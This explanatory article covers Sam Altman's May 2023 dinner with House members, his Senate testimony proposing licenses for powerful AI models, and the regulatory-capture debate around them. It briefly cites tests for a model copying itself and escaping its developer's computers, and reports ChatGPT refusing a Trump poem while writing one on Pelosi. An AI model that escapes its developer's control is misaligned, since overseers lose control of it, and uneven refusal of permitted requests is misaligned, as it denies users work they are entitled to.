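# Sam Altman's May 2023 dinner with House members and the charge of regulatory capture

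## The dinner of 15 May 2023 and what lawmakers said about it

On the evening of 15 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, demonstrated the chatbot ChatGPT to about 60 members of the US House of Representatives at a private dinner in the Capitol. The next morning, in his first testimony to Congress, he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, meaning that a company would need a permit that the government could withdraw to develop or release them. Critics objected that a company about to face regulation was teaching its regulators and proposing its own rules. They feared regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

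Altman, then 38, had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk and others while running the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The company started as a nonprofit, became a for-profit with capped earnings in 2019, and by the spring of 2023 had $13 billion of investment from Microsoft. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which writes text in response to typed prompts. The web-traffic firm Similarweb counted 266 million visits to the site in December and 1.76 billion in April, according to The Hill's *ChatGPT CEO heads to Congress as lawmakers face AI explosion*.

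Congress had no general law regulating AI at the time, and most federal guidance to the industry was voluntary. Few members felt equipped to write such a law. Only three of the 535 had a computer science degree, by TIME's count, and Ro Khanna, the California Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, told Semafor that "technological illiteracy" explained much of the delay. House leaders had begun teaching members about AI before the dinner. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) reported that Speaker Kevin McCarthy took members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course in 2022, and that in April 2023 two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, gave a briefing for the whole House that members described as "AI 101". Altman was therefore not the only person teaching Congress about AI that spring, but he had a stake in the rules that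 the MIT professors, as academics, did not have in the same way.

### Altman's contacts with Congress before the dinner

Altman began calling on lawmakers about two months after ChatGPT's release. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) reports that in the last week of January 2023 he explained to policymakers what the chatbot could and could not do, and told them OpenAI was on the path to "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that thinks and understands at a human level. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), the fullest record of what followed, reports that in January he also spoke at an off-the-record Aspen Institute breakfast for members of Congress, where he previewed GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. The article also describes a breakfast in the Capitol, probably the same one,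 where he demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers.

In March Altman met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, at OpenAI's San Francisco offices and told him that AI could devastate the labor market and shrink the working week from five days to one. He was back in Washington in early May for a White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Microsoft, Google and the AI start-up Anthropic. Asked afterwards whether the companies agreed on regulation, he told reporters they were "surprisingly on the same page", The Express Tribune reported. On that trip he also discussed regulatory ideas and China's progress in AI with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

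By 7 June, when The New York Times published its account, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. The May dinner alone could account for about 60 of them.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of public policy, led a team of five. She said Altman tried to accept as many such meetings as possible, and he had initiated some himself. The law firm DLA Piper began federal lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023, five months after the dinner, according to Bloomberg Law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on each other's draft memos and blog posts, and that the two companies coordinated their messages before the White House meeting.

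Altman had already called for AI regulation in 2015, when OpenAI was founded. He wrote in a blog post that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools, and that ideally regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". People who suspect regulatory capture can point to that phrase, because it leaves open who decides which companies are the good guys. Altman's defenders can respond that he wrote it seven years before the release of ChatGPT.

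### What Lieu had already proposed

Altman could not have used the dinner to give Lieu the idea of a federal AI agency, because Lieu had already proposed one. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) called for "a dedicated agency to regulate A.I." on 23 January 2023, almost four months before the dinner and two months before Lieu met Altman in San Francisco in March. Lieu and his staff had needed more than two years to write a bill on a single application, police use of facial recognition, and he concluded that Congress could never legislate use by use. He argued that an agency could move faster, hire experts and reverse its own mistakes. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration, which Congress set up even though the way drugs interact with millions of different bodies is also complicated and poorly understood.

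Lieu did not think a bill creating such an agency could pass right away. He proposed starting with a nonpartisan commission that would recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should regulate and what standards should apply. Lieu promoted the resulting bill with Representative Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat. It provided for 20 commissioners chosen by both parties and gave them a year to produce a final report (Selvin 2023, *Congressman Ted Lieu*).

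The op-ed does not mention licensing. Its comparison with the FDA suggests something similar, since drugs need FDA approval before sale, but Lieu used it only to show that Congress can create an expert regulator for something it does not fully understand. The idea of an agency was therefore circulating in Congress well before Altman's dinner with House members, but Lieu had not proposed licensing the most capable models. Semafor's article on Altman's January tour described Lieu's proposed agency under the heading "Room for Disagreement".

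Lieu had also been using ChatGPT in his own legislative work. It wrote the first paragraph of his op-ed, and three days later he introduced a House resolution that it had written in full. According to *REP LIEU INTRODUCES FIRST FEDERAL LEGISLATION EVER WRITTEN BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023), from Lieu's office, ChatGPT was told that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution supporting a focus on AI in Congress. Altman's demonstration at the dinner was nearly the same.

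### The evening

Lieu hosted the dinner with Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican. Each was vice chair of his party's organization in the House, which gave the evening a bipartisan standing that an invitation from OpenAI would have lacked. Johnson became Speaker that October, and Axios (2024) recalled the dinner when he was about to meet Altman again. The hosts gave different reasons for the dinner. Lieu told NBC News (*House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*) that the purpose was to "educate members". Johnson presented it as a step toward legislation. He spoke of AI's extraordinary potential, the "unprecedented threat" it posed to humanity, and calls for Congress to act "before it's too late". He called the discussion with Altman a timely and important part of that process.

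Only members were invited to the closed-door dinner, held on Monday night after House votes. More than 50 had accepted when NBC News reported on it the week before. Axios reported that around 60 came, The New York Times 60 and CNN more than 60, with Republicans and Democrats in roughly equal numbers. This was about one House member in seven. They questioned Altman for more than two hours according to Axios, and for two and a half according to The New York Times. A preview in The Hill, citing NBC, wrongly placed the dinner after Altman's testimony. NBC had said Monday, Lieu's office confirmed that day, and all the reports published afterwards agree.

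Over a buffet of roast chicken, potatoes and salad, Altman showed ChatGPT on a big screen. According to Lieu, he typed "Write a bill about naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu", then asked for a speech in which Johnson would introduce the bill. Lieu found the answers convincing and recalled chuckles and raised eyebrows. *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'*, by the Washington Post reporters Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus, cites an unnamed person in the room who gave a similar account but mentioned only the speech and called the bill a pretend one.

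The joke suited its audience, since naming post offices is about the most routine thing Congress does and every member present would have known the form. It was also an easy test, because such a bill follows a template, contains hardly any facts to get wrong, and does no harm if it is bad. Members who watched learned that the program could imitate congressional prose quickly, but very little about how often it makes things up or what a more capable successor might do. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calling the performance a "magic show".

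Besides the demonstration, the Post's source described a more serious conversation about how to ensure the United States leads the world in AI, and CNN's source said that most of those present acknowledged a need for regulation. It is unclear whether Altman raised licensing at the dinner, because the accounts in CNN, Axios, the Post and the Times do not mention it.

### What members said

Eshoo, who co-chaired the House AI Caucus, made the most enthusiastic comment on the record. "Members are learning a great deal from Sam Altman," she told Axios after the dinner. She called him "so forthcoming" and said there was nothing menacing about him. Lieu, speaking of Altman more generally, told The New York Times that he was "very direct".

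Khanna instead praised Altman for "ramping down the hype", which he told CNN was Altman's "most helpful contribution". Altman had stressed that AI is a tool and not a "creature", and that it helps with tasks, not jobs. This was much milder than what he had told Lieu in March about a one-day working week. It was also milder than the warning Johnson had issued to advertise the evening, and than parts of Altman's testimony the next day, when he again called AI a tool but accepted that it might eliminate some jobs entirely. He may have been answering different questions. Still, a member who had heard Altman only at the dinner, as Khanna heard it, would have left less worried about employment than Lieu had reason to be.

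Other reporters most often repeated the account of an unnamed attendee, who told CNN that lawmakers were "riveted" and that Altman showed off ChatGPT "to much amusement". "Riveted" is plausible, but it is one guest's description of the others. The Post's unnamed source may be the same person. The dinner was closed and left no transcript, so the coverage depends on guests' accounts. The members who spoke by name were the ones closest to the subject: a host, his partner on the commission bill, and the representative for Silicon Valley. For the mood of the other fifty or more, the press relied on one or two people whose names and interests the public does not know.

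Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, gave a less flattering account of Altman that week. In Fox News' *Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'*, she said she had confronted him about political bias in ChatGPT, and he had told her that the chatbot had no bias and was "50% Republican and 50% Democrat". She had asked it for a poem about Donald Trump, and it had declined because Trump was a controversial political figure. When she asked for one about Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker, it wrote four admiring stanzas. She said Altman called this "embarrassing" and concerning.

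Fox places the exchange at "a Monday AI briefing". This may well have been the dinner, which is the only meeting between Altman and House members that the other reports record for that Monday, but Fox does not say so. Cammack's test was better than the post office bill because she chose prompts on which the program might fail, compared the two results, and got Altman to concede a problem.

### The other meetings of that visit

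Accounts of Altman's two days in Washington sometimes conflate separate gatherings. Reports of the Monday dinner do not mention McCarthy. Zakrzewski and colleagues reported that he met Altman on Tuesday 16 May, after the Senate hearing, in a private session that also included Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and members of the AI Caucus. McCarthy had told Goba the week before that the House would keep holding briefings "to make sure we educate everybody on it". Lieu gave nearly the same reason for the dinner.

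Altman also briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks that Tuesday. In the evening he went to a second dinner, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, hosted for more than a dozen colleagues at the Harvest Tide Steakhouse on Capitol Hill. The three-hour hearing on Tuesday morning was Altman's only public event with Congress in those two days.

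## The licensing proposal at the Senate hearing

At 10 a.m. the day after the dinner, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was known as a critic of current AI. The subcommittee's chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, which had also written a politician's speech in front of members of Congress the day before.

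### How the proposal grew during the morning

Altman's opening statement had one sentence on licensing. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was a little weaker because he asked for "licensing or registration", and registration might only mean telling the government that a model exists. He did not ask for a new agency in either statement.

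Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked Gary Marcus which existing agency could handle the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus said that several could handle parts of them, but that the United States probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" because there were so many risks and following them took so much expertise.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then pressed the witnesses for yes-or-no answers. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. Graham asked whether the simplest and most effective course was to have an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus said "Absolutely". Altman also agreed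 that the agency should be able to take a license away.

Altman had a three-part plan ready when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licenses of developers who broke safety standards. He would base those standards on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

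Altman brought the idea of licensing to the hearing himself, but Marcus and Graham raised the idea of an agency before he endorsed it, and Lieu had called for one in January. VentureBeat's *In Senate testimony, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agrees with calls for an AI regulatory agency* reflects this order. Licensing probably appealed to senators partly because it is easy to understand. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes it as a solution that legislators can define easily and that "assigns the ultimate responsibility elsewhere".

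### How a license would work

Altman never described the whole procedure at once, but his spoken and written answers fit together fairly well. Congress or the agency would set the threshold. A company planning a model above it would need a license to develop the model, and would have to assess the risks and secure the model against theft or misuse. The company would then test the model for dangerous capabilities, and outside auditors would check the results against the government's standards. The company could release the model only if it passed. The agency would continue to monitor compliance and could withdraw the license if the company did not comply. Graham said the threat was that a company could "actually be taken out of business".

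This amounts to pre-release approval for the most capable models. Developers below the threshold would not need a license, but Altman said they would still have to follow some rules.

In written answers to senators dated 22 June (*Questions for the Record*), Altman (2023) compared AI licensing with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. These comparisons don't settle whether a license would cover a company or a single model, since a banking license covers a company, while a nuclear license covers a particular reactor. If an AI license worked like a bank's, OpenAI could release one model after another under the same permit, but if it worked like a reactor's, the agency would have to decide on each model separately. Altman told Kennedy that the agency would license "any effort" above the threshold, which could mean a company or a model.

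Altman also wanted the rules to apply beyond the United States, and cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but argued that American power over AI companies and the supply of advanced chips would let the US set standards that other countries would need to adopt. When Graham raised China, Altman said the arrangement did not have to be a world organization, as long as the controls had global effect.

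### The threshold and the tests

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what exactly the law would cover. Altman offered two possible thresholds. The easiest was compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but the government would have to keep adjusting that figure, for instance lowering it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold, which would require a license for any model that could do certain things, and he left the choice of those things "up to you all". When Ossoff pushed for examples, Altman named the ability to change a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

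A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, as Altman said, but it is harder to apply in a rule that covers development as well as release. A company can estimate before training how much computing power it will use, but it often cannot know what a model will be able to do until the model exists. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford University essay on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, warns more generally that lawyers may propose rules that are technically impossible.

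Altman's example of persuasion also made it unclear whether existing models would need a license. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence. Yet earlier in the hearing he had told Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an unpublished paper in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If persuasion were the test, GPT-4 might already have needed a license. Whether the rule covered anything OpenAI sold at the time would have depended on where the threshold was set, and Altman did not say where it should be. In June he again limited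 licensing to "future generations" of the most capable models and listed their definition among "many open questions".

The tests were also unsettled. Kennedy asked Altman at the hearing to send him details, and later asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman described OpenAI's own practice. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. The company set numerical targets for some risks, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse. For others, it relied on a broader judgment that its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a stable point. OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release, and Altman's answer was candid, but it gave Kennedy no list of pass marks that a regulator could adopt.

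Altman proposed that the government bring together "a broad range of experts and organizations" to write the standards and keep them up to date. A new agency would still have started from the companies' work, since the only developers of dangerous-capability tests he named in June were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". Axios noted on the day of the hearing that existing agencies had repeatedly asked Congress for help with staffing and funding.

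### IBM's dissent and Marcus's stricter version

Montgomery thought Altman's proposal regulated the wrong thing. She argued that a wrench can assemble a desk or an airplane, and that the rules for those products depend on their use and have little to do with the wrench. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) called regulating AI by its use "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, such as decisions on credit or hiring, and companies would have to assess the effects of those systems and test them for bias. She called regulating AI apart from its applications a "serious error".

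Graham was impatient with this position. When he asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, Montgomery said "I don't think so", and on licenses she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham said he could not understand doing without an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery softened her position somewhat later, when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency and she replied "Oh, absolutely". When he asked her to encourage Congress to design one, she talked about making sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

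In June, Montgomery (2023) returned to IBM's original position in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. She wanted existing agencies with technical expertise to enforce the rules and federal law to preempt state laws on similar concerns, and she wanted no new liability framework for AI. By April 2025, the company was rejecting licensing outright. An IBM official quoted in the Daily Tribune (2025) said a licensing regime would damage open innovation and risk a form of regulatory capture.

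Hirono gave the best reply to IBM at the hearing. The same program can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule based on use may come too late for a general-purpose tool. But Montgomery's approach was easier to put into practice. She said a lender that discriminates is responsible under existing law, whether a person or an AI tool made the decision.

Marcus agreed with Altman on licensing, but he wanted it to start sooner and cover more. He told Kennedy that there should be a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's, before a company introduces a system to roughly 100 million people. A monitoring agency should then be able to recall the system if problems appeared. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wrote that small research releases would need little more than registration. Large releases would require a safety case, a documented argument that the system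 is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. He also wanted licenses for all deployed generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, so that people could trace harm to its source.

Marcus would have applied the rule based on how many people a system would reach, whatever its capabilities. OpenAI would have found it hard to avoid such a rule because ChatGPT had so many users, while Altman's version would have exempted ChatGPT.

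### How senators received Altman

Durbin called the hearing "historic". He could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". That description fits Altman's manner better than his proposal. Altman supported some rules for existing products, including independent audits and labels on AI-generated images. But the most demanding rule he requested was for models that nobody had yet built, and IBM, which also testified, opposed it. Two years later he returned to the Senate with other technology executives who wanted minimal regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

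After Altman presented his three-point plan, Kennedy asked him, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" Altman said, "I love my current job," and the room laughed. Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, and Altman said OpenAI would be "happy to send you recommendations". Kennedy then asked about his pay. Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

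Will Oremus, one of the Post reporters who had covered the dinner, wondered in WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark* whether it still counted as regulatory capture if "they just hand you the keys". Kennedy was at least half joking about the job, but Altman's offer to suggest regulators was more practical, and no senator objected to it. Kennedy had begun by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, which helps explain why he looked to the industry for names.

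Blumenthal was even warmer. He said that many industries tell Congress they favor rules and then object to every actual rule, but that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part in these witnesses. He later told The New York Times that most witnesses arrive with talking points, but Altman "is having a conversation". Fung noticed that Booker repeatedly called Altman "Sam". Even Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity about the dangers.

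Congress had treated social media executives very differently. According to The New York Times, the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google had testified in recent years only after lawmakers threatened them with subpoenas and public embarrassment. Olson (2023), in *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, attributed much of the contrast to Altman's habit of agreeing with senators' fears and adding to them. Timing also helped. Fung pointed out that OpenAI had not yet had a high-profile mishap. Many senators also regretted Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and wanted to act earlier this time. Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that AI regulation was still in a "pre-politicization" phase, before party lines and major lobbying campaigns had formed.

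Some senators pressed Altman harder. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, repeatedly interrupted him to ask how OpenAI would pay musicians whose songs it used for training, and got no definite answer. Ossoff warned him that senators would look "very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the industry and asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman replied that he thought people already could.

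Hawley was also the most guarded about Altman afterwards. He told The New York Times that Altman seemed different and that it was nice of him to testify, but that senators should not be "too laudatory of his company just yet".

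## The charge of regulatory capture and the replies

Hawley had explained his caution at the hearing, saying that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He allowed that an AI agency might be different. Other critics used the same word that week for different complaints. Some thought licenses would shut out OpenAI's competitors, and some expected rules that would look strict but change little. Others objected to lawmakers learning about AI from Altman and cited the dinner as their main example.

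News reports tended to combine these complaints. The Verge, for instance, warned in one sentence of both "stifling smaller firms" and "introducing weak regulations". Both can happen, but showing each requires different evidence, and a reply that answers one complaint can give more grounds for another.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, lobbying that fails or leads to a good law is not capture. The dinner could not have been capture either, because Congress had not yet made any general rules for AI. At most it was a step toward capture, which the critics of May 2023 were predicting.

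### Licenses as a barrier to entry

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. Incumbents may welcome strict rules, including licensing, because the rules keep new entrants out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* used Stigler's theory to explain why Altman would invite regulation.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which distributes openly available AI models, compared a license to train a model to a license to write code. He expected licensing to "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity gave the clearest account of the mechanism in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s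 regulatory moat for AI*. It argued that compliance costs discourage entrepreneurs, while OpenAI could easily afford them because it already had billions in backing. In a later article for Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued that the price of chips and talent already made entry difficult, and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". Fortune (2023) quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's June warning of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

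Several of these critics had money at stake. Delangue and Mostaque ran AI companies that a licensing requirement might have burdened, and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, and cite Delangue and Andreessen among their examples. But Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, made the same argument from outside the industry. She told The New York Times that licensing and testing could benefit established companies like OpenAI, and that Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder".

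The argument would hold if a license cost, say, $10 million per model in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever the developer's size. That would add 1% to the costs of a large developer that spends $1 billion on each model, but double those of a small one that spends $10 million.

| Invented case | Extra cost for the large developer | Extra cost for the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Every model needs a license | 1% | 100% |
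| Only models above a capability threshold need one, and reaching it costs $100 million | 1% | None |
| The small developer grows and spends $100 million to reach the threshold | 1% | 10% |
| Better methods let the small developer reach the same threshold for $10 million | 1% | 100% |

A license with no threshold doubles the small developer's costs but barely raises the large developer's. If the threshold costs $100 million to reach, only the large developer pays for the license, which slightly helps its small competitor.

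That weakens the barrier argument but doesn't eliminate it. Americans for Prosperity objected that a start-up would have no incentive to grow past the point where the costs began. In the example, that cost is a 10% surcharge on a company nearly big enough to compete with OpenAI. AI also gets cheaper to build, so small developers will end up above the threshold unless someone raises it as methods improve. Lowering a computing-power threshold over time, as Altman had suggested to Ossoff, would keep the rule aimed at the same danger but would also bring in developers with less money.

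The example also leaves out developers who give their models away. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an agency that wanted the power to withdraw licenses might never grant one for an open model. That may have been a bigger threat than the fee to companies that depended on open models.

Altman had answered part of the charge at the hearing, before most of the critics spoke. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what dangers a new agency might bring. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China moved ahead, and it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Start-ups and open-source projects would still have to "comply with things", which he did not specify.

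Six days later, Altman was more definite in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". This is a good answer to Delangue, whose comparison with a license to write code works only if the rule covers everyone, but not to a company about to cross the threshold.

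Andreessen's word "cartel" fits another idea in the same post better than it fits licensing. OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new organization, to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. The purpose was safety, but agreements among competitors to improve their products more slowly normally raise antitrust concerns.

Booker asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies dominating AI. Altman expected only a small number to build the most advanced models, because of the resources required, and saw "benefits and dangers" in that. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to "keep a careful eye on". He also called for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors. But if a small number of companies is easier to supervise, a licensing agency has a reason to prefer fewer of them.

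Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and exclude competition and "responsible good guys". He appears to have counted the two companies testifying among the good guys, although IBM was itself large and OpenAI had Microsoft's backing.

### Weak rules that look strict

At the hearing, Marcus answered Welch's question after Altman and added regulatory capture to the list of perils. He warned that the government might appear to act when "it's more like greenwashing, and nothing really happens", while the burden of the rules kept out "the little players". A rule can be expensive to follow and still prevent no harm. In the invented example, the $10 million could all go on paperwork that makes no model safer.

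Marcus still supported an agency and believed that Altman was sincere, and he told Welch that he agreed with everything Altman had just said. But he distrusted the position the companies were in. He told the senators that "missions drift", that OpenAI had become "largely beholden to Microsoft", and that other people could buy a company like Altman's and do what they liked with it. Marcus had interests too, since he had founded AI companies and told TechCrunch that week that he was interested in a role in the agency.

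Marcus did not criticize the dinner in his testimony or in that interview. Fung, not Marcus, wrote that the warning about an agency "could have applied just as easily to Congress itself". In June, Marcus praised the senators in *Two models of AI oversight* for "genuine interest, and genuine humility", though he found some signals from governments worrying.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, expected licensing to become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would point to their license, carry on as before, and escape liability when something went wrong. Meredith Broussard of New York University told CNBC (2023) that Facebook had said for years that it was ready for regulation and then lobbied for the opposite. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, cited Clearview AI to The Verge as an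 example of how a company can bend a standard. The facial recognition company advertised its algorithms to police as "100 percent" accurate, a figure that experts say came from skewed tests. Altman's plan was open to the same problem because a regulator would have started from the companies' own tests.

Hawley's alternative, letting people sue, would partly avoid the problem, since a company that had won over an agency would still face juries. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and suits individual falsehoods better than misinformation produced in bulk.

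Oremus told WNYC Studios that Altman had invited some kinds of regulation but did not want limits on training with copyrighted work, disclosure of training data, or liability for harm. The transcript supports him best on training data, which Marcus raised repeatedly and Altman never offered to disclose. It supports him less well on liability, because Altman told Graham that there should be "clear responsibility by the companies" and told Hawley that clearer laws on consumer protection would be a good thing.

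OpenAI's May post strengthens this complaint but weakens the one about barriers to entry, because a high threshold would exempt ChatGPT as well as start-ups. The post described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies". At the hearing Altman had called independent audits of models "very important", but six days later he and his co-authors listed audits among the burdens that less capable models should not face. OpenAI could reply that strict rules for current models would hurt small developers most. That would be true of a rule based on capability alone, but not of Marcus's proposal, which depended on how many people a system reached.

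### Access, expertise and admiration

A company can also influence regulation without lying or paying bribes, long before anyone drafts a rule. Wei and colleagues call it agenda-setting when a company affects which problems lawmakers notice. They class influence over whose judgment lawmakers trust as a form of cultural capture, in which policymakers defer to people with technical or social status.

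Bender objected to the "magic show" and also to the timing of the dinner, which came just before a hearing meant to inform regulation. "Politicians, like journalists, must resist the urge to be impressed," she told CNN. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, thought that some of the praise for Altman sounded like "celebrity worship" and that fans do not ask hard questions. Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, said the dinner guests seemed "deeply influenced to appreciate his product". Mitchell worried that talking to industry first had "primed" lawmakers, who could have asked the companies last.

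None of these critics was at the dinner, and Noble was judging all the guests by the public remarks of a few. West, who also found the guests' praise surprising, conceded that they might just be trying to understand a new market. Mitchell was only partly right about the order, because the MIT professors had briefed the House before the dinner, but Altman's visits to lawmakers had begun even earlier.

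Some critics also wanted more of the access Altman had. Google had forced Mitchell out after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of language models, and Oremus pointed out that the hearing included none of the people who had given those early warnings. Noble complained that the leading researchers on AI's harms got neither White House invitations nor federal research money. They therefore had a personal interest in the argument, but most were asking Congress to hear from more people, including auditors, labor experts and people whom AI systems had harmed.

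By September some senators were objecting too. When Schumer invited technology executives to a closed forum on AI, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said "tech billionaires want to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked". Hawley called it "ridiculous" that "monopolists" were telling senators how to write the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Altman's dinner was also closed, but members could question him directly, which Warren said senators could not do at the forum.

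OpenAI replied that it had been talking to policymakers for years. Makanju told The New York Times that Altman had long thought it better to engage with regulators early. In a 2018 mission statement, OpenAI promised to put safety first, and in 2021 it sent Sutskever, then its chief scientist, to show lawmakers the image generator DALL-E. The company said it wanted to close the knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. Makanju's account makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the strategy for the 2023 hearing. It doesn't rebut Schaake's criticism, because a company can sincerely want to teach lawmakers and still benefit from doing so.

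A broader defense is that the government needs the companies' knowledge to regulate AI well. This was still in dispute in April 2026, when Altman published new policy proposals and Chalfant (2026) collected three views in Semafor's *Debatable*. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said governments were so far behind that they often didn't know what to ask. He said industry had distinct knowledge of what new models could do and how well tests worked, and that rules that ignored it could cause harm. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence in government, agreed that officials should collect as much information from companies as they could, but thought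 AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

All three would let companies supply facts, so they disagree less than they seem to. But a government without its own experts cannot tell which facts a company has left out, so a company that supplies information comes close to writing the rules. Chilukuri wanted to narrow the gap in expertise but said it would take time. Marcus had been more optimistic in 2023. He told TechCrunch that there were 100,000 computer scientists with some relevant expertise, many of whom did not work for Google or Microsoft, though he admitted that recruiting enough auditors was "a real worry".

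### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, to find out which kinds of influence mattered most. They showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The interviewees, all anonymous, included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from American, European and British think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that builds general-purpose AI.

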